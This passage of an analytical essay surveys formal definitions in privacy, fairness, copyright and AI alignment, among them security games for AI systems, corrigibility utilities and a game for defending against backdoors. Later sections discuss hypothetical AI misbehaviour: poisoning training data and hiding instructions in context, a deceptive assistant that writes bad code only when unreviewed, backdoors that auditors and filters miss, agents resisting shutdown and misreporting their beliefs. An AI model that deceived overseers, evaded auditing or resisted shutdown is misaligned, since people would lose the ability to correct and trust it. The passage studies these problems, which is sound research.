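Encryption avoids this problem because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. With published statistics, the honest reader and the adversary may be the same person, so any information useful to the reader is also available to the adversary.

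### Differential privacy

Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith developed a weaker goal, which compares two worlds that both contain the published statistics. In one the database includes a particular person's record, and in the other it does not. Let K be the randomised procedure that turns a database into published results. K is ε-differentially private if, for all databases D1 and D2 that differ in at most one record, and every set S of possible results,

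Pr[K(D1) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D2) is in S].

Suppose an insurer consulting the statistics would turn Gross down with probability 10% if her record were missing. With ε = 0.1, including her record can raise that probability to at most about 11%. Someone may still learn her height, but they would have learned it without her record too, so the definition does not count this as a failure.

The definition doesn't limit the adversary's computing power or background knowledge. Proofs that a procedure satisfies it therefore need no hardness assumption, and a quantum computer would not affect them. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) gives the guarantee in words: whatever else adversaries know, they draw the same conclusions whether or not my data is included. ("The same" here means nearly the same, by an amount that depends on ε.)

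*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) traces one way of satisfying the definition to randomised response, a survey method that Warner introduced in 1965, before the definition existed. In a common version, a survey asks 10,000 people whether they have ever taken an illegal drug, and each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Each answer is therefore true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

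Somebody who has taken drugs says "yes" with probability 3/4, and somebody who has not says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for the answer "no", so e^ε = 3 and

ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

An observer who thought there was a 10% chance that a person had taken drugs would raise that to 25% after hearing a "yes", but the person could still plausibly say that the coin had determined the answer.

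The researcher can still estimate how many people in the group have taken drugs. If 30% have, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.3 × 3/4 + 0.7 × 1/4 = 40%. The researcher can work backwards from that 40% to get 2 × (40% − 25%) = 30%. With 10,000 people, the coin tosses usually shift this estimate by less than two percentage points.

If people trust the organisation collecting their data, it can count the true answers and add noise only to the total. One record changes a count by at most 1, and Dwork shows that random noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to provide ε-differential privacy. At ε = 1.1, the published count would be off by about one person, whereas randomised response would typically be off by dozens. At ε = 0.1, the average error is 10, which hardly matters for a city but could obscure the count for a village.

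Each further answer about the same people weakens the privacy guarantee. Two counts with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of up to 0.2, and somebody who could ask the same question thousands of times could average out the noise. However, if a table divides people among 50 states, adding or removing one person changes only one cell, so giving each cell the noise needed for a single count protects the whole table.

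### Why ε cannot be negligible

Cryptographers want an adversary's advantage to be negligible, and a careful designer might ask for the same of ε. But then the statistics would be useless. Dwork shows that if c people's records change, the limit on the ratio grows from e^ε to e^(εc). Suppose a town has 1,000 people and ε is 2^−40, a typical cryptographic margin. Changing everybody's record then changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most

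e^(1,000 × 2^−40) ≈ 1.000000001.

In differential privacy, ε limits how much one person's record can affect the probability of any published result. If ε were negligible in the cryptographic sense, all the records together would also have a negligible effect, because a database contains only a polynomial number of them. A statistics office would then be almost exactly as likely to publish any given figure if a whole town had a disease as if nobody did. To be useful, ε must be at least roughly 1/n for a database of n people. In a town of 1,000 people with ε = 0.1, changing one record can change the probability of a given figure by a factor of at most e^0.1, while changing all of them can change it by a factor of up to e^100. The office can therefore publish informative statistics about the town while revealing little about each resident.

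The same reasoning applies to training data. Villa and colleagues conclude that existing approaches to keeping it confidential fundamentally conflict with usefulness. In their game, the adversary chooses all but one of n training examples and offers two candidates for the last. The challenger picks one by coin toss and trains a model. The adversary then inspects the model and guesses which candidate the challenger used.

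Their proof concerns a classifier trained on pictures labelled "cat" or "dog". Swap the labels one at a time until every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". A good classifier trained on the first set of labels should call a new cat "cat", and one trained on the last set should call it "dog". The behaviour has to change somewhere along the way, but each step alters only one example, and the game limits how much one example can matter. If a is the adversary's best advantage over guessing, the classifier is right with probability at most

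1/2 + n × a.

If the advantage a is negligible, the classifier is therefore hardly better than a coin toss. But once n × a reaches 1/2, the bound is at least 1 and no longer limits the probability. Differential privacy with ε = 0.01 is strong protection by most standards, since the adversary guesses correctly at most 50.25% of the time, so a = 0.0025. For 10,000 pictures, the bound is then 25.5.

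A simple example shows that the conflict disappears at this level. Suppose a program can already sort the pictures into two piles and needs the labels only to learn which pile people call "cat". It counts how many of the 10,000 labels fit one of the two possible namings. The count is 10,000 if that naming is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then adds random noise with an average size of 100 to the count, which gives ε = 0.01. This noise will almost never move the count across 5,000, so the program learns the right names without depending noticeably on any one label.

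The theorem therefore rules out cryptographic secrecy for every training example, the same limit that Dwork's calculation gives for statistics. It still allows useful protection, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy a model would lose at a particular ε. Villa and colleagues think that protecting every example is excessive. A developer could instead remove confidential material or stop the model from repeating it, but somebody would first have to identify what is confidential, which is another difficult classification problem.

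### The 2020 census and the choice of ε

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. Ted Desfontaines explains in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that from 1990 to 2010 the bureau had relied mainly on swapping details between randomly chosen records, but then found that it could reconstruct individual records from the published tables fairly easily by solving equations. For example, if a block has three residents with an average age of 30, a median age of 24 and an oldest resident of 60, their ages add up to 90, so the third resident must be 6. Differential privacy adds noise to the published figures, which makes this calculation unreliable.

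According to Desfontaines, the bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped these attacks. The bureau set the parameters to preserve as much accuracy as it could at an acceptable level of protection, rather than to achieve a strong provable guarantee. For the data used to draw electoral districts, it announced a total ε of 19.61, under a common relaxation of the definition that allows the limit to fail with a tiny probability. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the theorem alone would allow some result to be 330 million times more likely with a person's record than without it.

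Companies have chosen large values too. In 2017 Jun Tang and others examined Apple's collection of data from Mac computers and calculated that the total ε could reach 16 every day. Apple disputed the analysis. A company can truthfully say that it uses differential privacy whether its ε is 0.1 or 16, and few customers would know to ask for the value.

A large ε, like a loose reduction, gives only an upper limit and does not show that a system leaks. Noise can defeat known reconstruction methods even where the formal guarantee is weak, but users are then relying on the failure of known attacks, much as they did with ciphers before 1982.

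Even a small ε can protect less than people expect. The definition hides one record, but a person's secret may appear in 20 emails, and if each email counts as a record, the limit for all of them is e^(20ε). Relatives' records can also reveal things about somebody who stayed out of the database. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* describes a dispute about whether the definition implicitly assumes that people's data are independent. The assumption is unnecessary if the definition only limits what including a record causes, but it is needed to limit what others can infer about the person, which is probably what most people mean by privacy.

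The noise made the 2020 figures less accurate and the inaccuracy much more visible, which angered many people who used them. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned random noise from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The agencies must prefer coarsening, such as rounding or grouping, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban covers swapping and synthetic data but does not affect figures already published.

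The order rules out differential privacy at every ε, because the definition requires randomness. Suppose 14 people in a table have some characteristic, and Gross may be a fifteenth. Rounding to the nearest ten, the bureau publishes 20 if she has the characteristic and 10 if she doesn't. An adversary who knows about the other 14 can then tell whether she has it. No finite ε allows a result that is certain in one case and impossible in the other.

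The agencies' legal duty of confidentiality has not changed, so they must publish less detail or accept more risk. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand. Johnson and Bowen point out in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the Census Bureau had previously simulated attacks on methods like those of 1980 and judged them insufficient. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), from an association of people who use public data, argues that rounding is often less accurate than modern noise. It warns that figures for small places may disappear, and notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. By August the order had also indefinitely delayed one year's results from the American Community Survey,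 a major source of local data. In mid-2027, the bureau plans to show a sample of its new approach for the 2030 census.

Differential privacy makes explicit what must be given up for protection, and the government decided that it did not want to accept that form of tradeoff, although nobody had found an error in the mathematics. People may reject a tradeoff even when a formal definition makes it clear.

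### Fairness

With secrecy, several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent. With fairness, reasonable definitions contradict each other. Consider a program that predicts which defendants will commit another crime, and suppose people ask three things of it:

- Of the people it labels high-risk, the same proportion should reoffend in every group.
- Of the people who will reoffend, it should catch the same proportion in every group.
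- Of the people who will not reoffend, it should wrongly label the same proportion in every group.

Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B will reoffend. The program below meets the first two demands.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| All labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, will reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
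| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |

Someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk in group A as in group B. The program could equalise the two rates by wrongly labelling 16 people in group B instead of 4, but then only 50% of the people it labelled high-risk in group B would reoffend, compared with 80% in group A.

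Better engineering short of perfect prediction would not help. Let p be the proportion of a group that reoffends, v the proportion of high-risk labels that are right, and t the proportion of reoffenders whom the program catches. The proportion of innocent people it wrongly labels is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If v and t are the same for both groups but p is not, the result must differ between the groups, unless the program makes no false accusations or catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for risk scores.

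The conflict had already arisen over COMPAS, a program that some American courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of black defendants as higher-risk but only 23% of white ones. The program's developer replied that its ratings were about equally accurate for both groups. Both could be right because they were using different definitions of fairness. The theorem shows that the ratings can't satisfy both definitions here, but whose complaint matters more depends on what the ratings are for and how much harm a wrong one does.

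### Copyright

A generative model can reproduce parts of the books or pictures it learned from. To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the original and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to it. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) defines near access-freeness, which is based on these two tests.

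For each copyrighted work C, they imagine a "safe" model trained without access to C. The real model is k-near access-free if, for every work C, every prompt x and every output y,

Pr[the real model gives y on x] ≤ 2^k × Pr[the safe model for C gives y on x].

If the safe model would produce something substantially similar to C with probability 2^−100, and k is 20, the real model does so with probability at most 2^−80. This resembles differential privacy, but a developer can achieve it without adding noise to the training. One method splits the training data in two, so that no work appears in both halves, and trains a model on each. It then takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each possible output and scales the results to add up to 1. If one model has memorised a poem, the other was not trained on it and gives it a tiny probability, so the combined model will rarely produce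 it.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users copy its training data word for word. In the simplest case, k = 1, so the real model can be at most twice as likely as the safe model to give any answer. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a random bit, and the real model answers prompt j with the j-th bit of the training data. The real model gives that bit with probability 1, exactly twice the safe model's 1/2, so it satisfies the definition. A user who asks for every bit in turn gets the whole dataset. Near access-freeness limits each answer separately, while differential privacy limits what the trained model as a whole can depend on.

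Cohen also showed that the method of combining two models can fail on a single prompt. With a specially designed training procedure, the model outputs an entire book when prompted with a description of the book's ideas, which copyright does not protect. The bound k depends on the prompt here, and for that prompt it is too large to guarantee any useful protection. Both examples are contrived, and Cohen accepts that the definition may still be useful in many ordinary cases. But a definition meant to provide provable protection should rule out such failures.

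Legal scholars objected to the definition for other reasons. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argued, as Cohen recounts, that it gets the law wrong, because someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran, in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), argued that copying is not always infringement. The law lets anyone reuse ideas and sometimes permits copying protected expression as fair use, so courts that adopted such a test could undermine the purposes of copyright. Critics also doubted that developers could remove every duplicate from the data. A famous poem appears on thousands of web pages, and the two-model method fails if both halves of the data contain it.

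Cohen's alternative accounts for the user's role in copying. If a user types in a poem and asks for it back, any model will reproduce it, and the user is at fault. Cohen therefore imagines a "clean room" in which the user works with a model trained without the poem or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if they would copy an excluded work in the clean room with probability at most β. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ when using the real model. This definition covers any number of prompts. Under mild assumptions about how many ways people can express the same idea, it also rules out the counterexamples to the earlier definition.

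Differentially private training meets the new definition if at most one item in the data derives from any copyrighted work. The risk is then at most about

κ = e^ε × β × N,

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the data draws on. Take ε = 5 and N = 200,000. Somebody writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk, which requires a β of about 3 × 10^−9. A novelist who wanted a risk of one in a billion would need about 3 × 10^−17. (The paper's own figures for these cases are 10^−6 and 10^−15, which do not fit its formula.) Cohen guesses that a careful person can achieve a β between 10^−6 and 10^−9, so the guarantee might just cover the toast but would not help the novelist. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest for this reason.

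The definition also leaves the hardest questions to the law, because it takes as given which works are "substantially similar" and which derive from others. The proof therefore holds whatever a court decides, but the developer needs a list of which works derive from which to prepare the data, and nobody has one. The challenger in an encryption game can check who won by comparing two bits, but the equivalent check here may require a trial, and American courts do not all use the same test. Even a user who meets Cohen's standard could be held liable, because infringement under US law generally does not require intent to copy. Cohen argues that this may be unjust when a model did the copying, and proposes a policy for deciding when the user should be compensated.

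## Formal definitions of alignment for a whole AI system

Definitions of privacy, fairness and copyright each cover one aspect of a system's behaviour, but a definition of alignment would have to cover all of it. Researchers have tried two approaches. One is a security game in which the adversary wins by making the system give a bad answer. The other treats alignment as agreement between people and AI systems about what is good, and adds a separate guarantee that the system will accept correction.

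### A security game for AI systems

Villa and colleagues treat chatbots, classifiers and agents as one type of object, which they call an AIOracle. It works in two phases. In the learning phase, the developer collects data and trains a model on it, often in several rounds, such as general training followed by fine-tuning. In the inference phase, the system takes a prompt and context, such as the developer's instructions or a retrieved document, and uses the model to produce a result. For an agent, the result may be a program to run. If a user asks for a summary of unread emails, the first result might be code that fetches the emails and calls the model again to summarise them.

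This definition covers only syntax, so a system that answers every question with "elephants can fly" is also an AIOracle. A predicate, φ, defines good behaviour. For each combination of prompt, context and result, φ is 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise.

Completeness measures how well the system does when nobody interferes with it. An AIOracle is p-complete if, for every feasible algorithm that chooses a prompt and context without seeing the trained model,

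Pr[φ(prompt, context, result) = 1] ≥ p.

This is strict because one of those algorithms always submits the hardest question. If a chatbot answers 99.9% of its users' questions well but nearly always fails on one particular puzzle, p is close to 0. A benchmark score is an average, so it does not measure p.

In the security game, the adversary chooses the prompt, and the definition can also grant it any of these powers:

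- seeing the model after a round of training
- changing the training data in a round
- choosing the context, as an attacker does by hiding instructions in a web page
- querying the finished model without seeing inside it.

The adversary wins if φ is 0 for the result. A second predicate, ψ, excludes trivial wins. For instance, an adversary that fills the training data with claims that elephants can fly should not win by asking whether they can. Users of the definition must decide what ψ excludes, much as the designers of session-key definitions had to decide which instances were fresh.

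The baseline is the failure rate without an attack, so the adversary's advantage is

Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p).

If p is 0.95 and the adversary can make the system fail 12% of the time, its advantage is 7 percentage points. The adversary's advantage can be low even when the system behaves badly. If every answer is bad, p is 0, and even an adversary that always wins has an advantage of 0. Users therefore need to know both p and the upper bound ε on the advantage, because the chance of a bad answer under attack can be as high as (1 − p) + ε.

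### Combining a system that proposes with one that checks

Villa and colleagues also show how to build a good system from two simpler ones. Suppose φ combines φ1, which requires the answer to be harmless, and φ2, which requires it to be correct and useful. A "creative" system proposes an answer that should satisfy φ2. A "boring" system then decides from the prompt and the answer whether φ1 holds. The user gets the answer if the boring system accepts it and an empty answer otherwise. They prove that if both components are complete and secure, the combination is complete and secure for φ1 and φ2 together. The proof is a reduction that turns any attack on the combination into an attack on one component by simulating the other.

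The theorem itself contains no numbers, but its proof does. If the checker is p1-complete and the proposer is p2-complete, the combination is p-complete with

p ≥ p1 + p2 − 1.

If two components each succeed 99% of the time, the combination succeeds at least 98% of the time, since in the worst case their failures never coincide. Losses under attack add to these failures, so an adversary with an advantage of at most 1% against each component can make the combination fail up to 4% of the time. In cryptography, all of these terms would normally be negligible, and so would their sum. With 1% failure rates, one proposer and 99 checkers have a guaranteed success rate of only 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, even without an adversary.

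The proof does not account for another kind of loss. Suppose a user asks how to unblock a drain, and the proposer suggests a mixture of chemicals that works but gives off poisonous gas. The proposer succeeds, because φ2 requires only a correct and useful answer. The checker also succeeds, by rejecting the answer. But the user then gets an empty answer, which is useless, so the combination fails although neither component does. If this happened with every question, the combination's completeness would be 0 instead of 0.98.

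One way to fix this is to count how often the proposer gives harmful answers to honest questions. If it does so with probability at most q, then

p ≥ p1 + p2 − 1 − q.

With q = 5%, the guarantee falls from 98% to 93%. Another option is to let φ accept refusals, but then somebody would have to specify when a refusal is acceptable. Otherwise, a system that refused everything would always satisfy φ.

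A good checker may also need a lot of compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter that uses much less compute than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Villa and colleagues accept that a checker may have to be about as complex as the system it checks.

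### A game that nobody can referee

The central difficulty is that nobody can implement φ, as Villa and colleagues state. The game is still well defined, because once somebody fixes φ as a mathematical function, every system has a definite p and every adversary has a definite advantage. But the challenger has to evaluate φ to decide who has won. Since no program can do that, people would have to judge the answers, and they might disagree or miss a subtle harm.

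A definition can be useful even if part of it is impossible to compute. Semantic security is an example, but cryptographers can use an equivalent indistinguishability game instead, which a simple program can score. Nobody has found such an equivalent for φ. The composition proof does not need one because it only passes along the adversary's choices and never evaluates φ. Basing a system's security on a hard mathematical problem would be more difficult. The Goldwasser–Micali reduction recognises squares by checking whether the adversary guessed correctly, but a reduction cannot check for a win that depends on φ.

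Somebody also has to decide whose φ to use. Villa and colleagues expect users, developers and regulators to disagree, and define φ relative to the system's design objectives. A government could choose a φ that requires censorship, and a system that satisfied it would count as secure. φ also evaluates one exchange at a time, as near access-freeness does for copyright. Unless the context includes earlier answers, a thousand answers might each satisfy φ but together reveal a secret.

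φ also does not depend on who is asking, so if an attacker and a defender send the same prompt in the same context, it must treat the same answer the same way for both. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* illustrates the problem with an attacker and a defender looking for treasure that is equally likely to be in either of two places. Each searches one place, and they share the treasure if both find it. Without advice, each gets half of it on average. If an AI system tells only the defender where to look, the defender's average share rises to three quarters, because the attacker searches the wrong place half the time. If the system tells both, each gets half.

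More generally, the paper proves that in zero-sum games where the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender, public advice that always lets the defender play optimally also lets the attacker do so. Revealing only part of the information can sometimes help the defender alone. Otherwise, the system needs information about whom it is advising. A developer could vet users, or the system could ask questions that a genuine victim would find easier to answer than an attacker would, though attackers can learn to lie.

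Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, break the judgement into smaller ones. An instruction to delete a file may be routine or an attack, depending on who gave it and why. Their definition requires that an agent pursue an authorised goal, that each action serve that goal, that instructions come from authenticated sources and that information stay within the permitted limits. Five "oracle functions" supply the facts needed to check these conditions, though the researchers accept that perfect versions may not exist. A program could make some of the smaller judgements, since computers already keep track of who is logged in and who may read a file. It is much harder to determine which piece of text made a neural network act, or whether the action served the user's purpose.

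### Alignment as agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, defines alignment as approximate agreement. There are N agents, including people and AI systems, and M objectives. Each objective f_j gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. For example, it might score how safe a treatment is for a patient, depending on the patient's condition. No agent knows the state for certain, and each starts with its own beliefs and information. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k,

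Pr[|E_i(f_j) − E_k(f_j)| ≤ ε] > 1 − δ,

where E_i(f_j) is the score that agent i expects. With ε = 0.05, a doctor who expects a safety score of 0.90 and an AI system that expects 0.87 agree closely enough. If the system expected 0.70, they would not.

Nayebi proves that for some choices of objectives, beliefs and information, every method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

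bits of communication. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this figure, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, and Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable.

However, the bound is small unless there are very many objectives. With 100 objectives, 10 agents and ε = 0.01, it is about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves out. If a situation has 100 yes-or-no features and every combination of them needs its own objective, there are 2^100 objectives and agreement is infeasible. The theorem does not show that human values require that many objectives. It is also a worst-case result, so the objectives people care about may be much easier to agree on than the ones in the proof.

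A stronger bound applies to a narrower class of methods, in which each bit changes the agents' beliefs only gradually and they first reconcile their initial beliefs in a particular way. It is on the order of

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the initial beliefs are. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion states. With ν = 0.5, two agents would then need around 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes, to agree on a single objective. Ten more features would multiply that by about a thousand.

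Nayebi also gives a method by which ideal reasoners always reach agreement, in a number of messages that grows only polynomially with M, N and D. The guarantees are far worse for agents with limited computing power. If two such agents must hold a conversation that resembles one between ideal reasoners, the bound for a single objective is about 10^(10^13) calculations, even with very loose tolerances. This is an upper bound for one method, so it does not show that agreement must take that long. But any agents that learn by sampling are slow to notice disagreements about rare events. If two agents disagree only about something that happens once in a million cases, they will need about a million samples to notice. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating on the most dangerous cases instead of covering everything.

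This definition takes the objectives as given, so somebody still has to write them. In the version for agents with limited computing power, every agent can evaluate each objective for any state, which assumes away much of the difficulty of φ. The definition also has no adversary, because it assumes the agents report their expectations honestly. Nayebi notes that strategic misreporting could only make agreement harder. A deceptive AI system could report 0.90 whatever it believed. Even honest agreement covers only the agents' beliefs, not their actions. An objective can score which action is best, but an AI system might agree with a doctor about the best treatment and still give the patient a different one.

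### Corrigibility

The first lower bound favours small sets of objectives, and Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes one for corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown. It is based on five requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues published in 2015:

1. The agent shuts down when asked.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button.
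3. It does not press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also accept shutdown.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Researchers still disagree about what the requirements should be. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that Soares and colleagues' broader idea of corrigibility also included repairing broken safety measures. The paper drops the third requirement, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage people to shut it down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) keeps the list and modifies any given goal so that an agent pursuing it meets the first three requirements and the last. It also offers an extension for the fourth.

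An agent that maximises a single score has a reason to resist shutdown if it expects to score more by staying on. Nayebi proves that no ordinary reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment where the agent can shut down or tamper with its own rewards, and where some catastrophes earn it a positive reward. Nayebi proposes ranking five separate utilities and weighting them so that the lower ones can never outweigh the higher ones.

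In the simplest version, the assistant has three options. It can act at once, which disables the off switch, it can propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, or it can shut itself down. These weights would satisfy the theorem if every irreversible action lowered the fourth utility by at least 0.5:

| What the utility rewards | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | −1 or 1 | 10 |
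| Leaving the off switch as it was | −1 to 0 | 7 |
| Saying only true things | −1 or 1 | 6 |
| Avoiding irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Being useful | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Waiting scores 10 and acting at once scores −10, a difference of 20. Waiting leaves the switch alone, so acting at once cannot gain anything on the second utility. Acting at once could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 on the other three, so an assistant that maximises the total always waits. Nayebi proves that such an assistant meets every requirement except the fourth, which does not arise in a single step. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that, if the system maximises expected utility, a strict ranking is necessary, not just sufficient, for shutdown commands to take priority over every other task.

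The assistant has to seek approval for every action, so one that takes 10,000 steps needs 10,000 approvals. Those approvals also have to be sound. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can do more harm than good, for example by obeying somebody who approves bad proposals. The guarantee of benefit assumes that the person chooses shutdown whenever that would be better than letting the assistant act.

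A real system would have to learn these utilities and would make mistakes. Nayebi shows that the chance of failure in a single step is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error),

where C depends on the weights and is 3.2 for those in the table. If both errors are 0.001, the chance of failure is at most 1.6%. If both are 0.1, the bound is 160%, which guarantees nothing. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the learned score to be within the limit for every possible history. Training usually controls only the average error on the cases it samples, and Nayebi's own result about rare events suggests how hard it would be to do more.

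The limit on planning error is an even stronger assumption, because it means the assistant maximises the intended score almost perfectly. A model that had learned to pursue something else would violate it. The theorem therefore shows what a suitably motivated assistant would do, but not how to train one.

Nayebi extends the theorem to many steps and to new agents the assistant creates, which must inherit its utilities. A score one step later counts for γ times as much as one now. Each safety margin must exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the sum of the weights when usefulness ranges from −1 to 1. The smallest margin is less than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and W is more than four times that weight, so γ must be less than 1/9. With the weights in the table, it must be less than 0.01. Such an assistant would hardly plan ahead, since even with γ = 1/9, a benefit three steps away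 would count for 1/729 as much as an immediate one.

The bound on failure also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With γ = 0.05, ten steps multiply the errors by about 540 billion. The multi-step guarantee of net benefit is narrower, because it permits no error and requires every safe step to be as useful as the scale allows. A different proof might avoid these conditions, since the first four utilities concern only the current step.

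Designers would also have to specify a lot by hand. A program can easily check whether the assistant waited for approval, and engineers can test whether the off switch works. But the truthfulness utility assumes that the assistant speaks a finite formal language in which every sentence is either true or false in each state of the world, and no such language covers everything people say in English. Designers must also choose which effects count as irreversible and define what "useful" means, and these choices bring back the judgements contained in φ. In an earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025) described learning accurate versions of the utilities as an ordinary machine-learning task. The published version presents the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate, not as a ready-made solution for current language models.

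Finally, an attacker might overwrite the assistant's utilities. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent could ever violate corrigibility. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Nayebi therefore suggests auditing a limited number of steps, and states that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero.

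Requiring an auditor to decide whether an agent could ever misbehave seems too strong. An agent could pick a random candidate solution to a logic puzzle and misbehave only if the solution was correct. To decide whether it could ever misbehave, even in one step, the auditor would have to decide whether the puzzle had a solution, and no known polynomial-time algorithm does this for every puzzle. An auditor who runs the agent many times can show that violations are uncommon, but would probably miss a backdoor that responds to a single secret input.

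## A game that defines defence against backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its behaviour on a secret trigger input but on almost no other inputs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines defence against backdoors as a game. A program can determine who wins this game, unlike the games based on φ.

They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only while it sees signs that it is in training. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code except when it can tell that nobody will review it. If training never includes such a task, the assistant looks the same there as an honest one. In the analogy, the honest assistant is the original model, the deceptive one is the backdoored model, and the unreviewed task is the trigger. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy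 for Deceptive Alignment*, points out that training on human feedback improves average behaviour but gives no good guarantee about the worst case.

Under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably undetectable to anyone who has the model but no particular input to check. Christiano and his co-authors therefore give the defender the easier task of deciding, while the model is running, whether a single input is the trigger. This is enough if the operator can then block the model's answer.

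### The moves of the game

The game uses functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1. Both players know the class of functions, F, which might contain every neural network of a certain design.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. The challenger draws a trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker picks an altered function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but differ from f with probability at most ε on a random input from D.
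4. The challenger tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f*. To exclude trivial wins for the attacker, the defender also wins if the challenger gives it an f* that breaks the rule in step 3. The defender sees a complete description of the function it is given but never sees the other function. It also knows ε and can draw more inputs from D and evaluate the function on them.

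The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is trivial.

The game counts any departure from f on the trigger as a backdoor, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. This makes the winning rule precise, but it also limits the definition to changes to f. The defender is still supposed to accept f even if f itself behaves badly.

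### Why the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger

An attacker who could choose the trigger could take any two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input where the functions differ. Either function could then be the "original", so the defender would have no basis for telling which one was backdoored. Christiano and colleagues use a class of very simple functions to show that drawing the trigger at random is not enough to prevent this.

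Each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. With 10-bit inputs, there are 1,024 such functions. Suppose every input is equally likely under D, and the attacker sees the trigger before choosing f. The attacker picks the f that outputs 1 on the trigger, and an f* that outputs 1 on another input chosen at random. The two functions differ on two of the 1,024 inputs, so the attacker's choice is allowed if ε is at least 0.2%.

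The defender then receives one of two things:

- f, which answers 1 on a random input (the trigger), together with a fresh random input
- f*, which answers 1 on a random input, together with the trigger, which is also random.

These look exactly alike, so no defender can win more than half the time, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker cheats by starting with a function that has a special case at the trigger and then removing the special case.

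In the actual game, the attacker must commit to f before the challenger draws the trigger. Suppose f outputs 1 on input 300 and the trigger is 712. The only function in the class that differs from f on 712 is the one that outputs 1 there, so the attacker must use it. The defender can reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input. This strategy fails only if the random input or the trigger is 300, so the defender wins with probability 1,023/1,024.

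### What an unlimited defender can achieve

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class F is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, which is the largest number d such that functions in F can produce all 2^d patterns of 0s and 1s on some set of d inputs. The class in the example has VC dimension 1, because its functions can output either 0 or 1 on any one input, but no function in it outputs 1 on two inputs.

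For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)),

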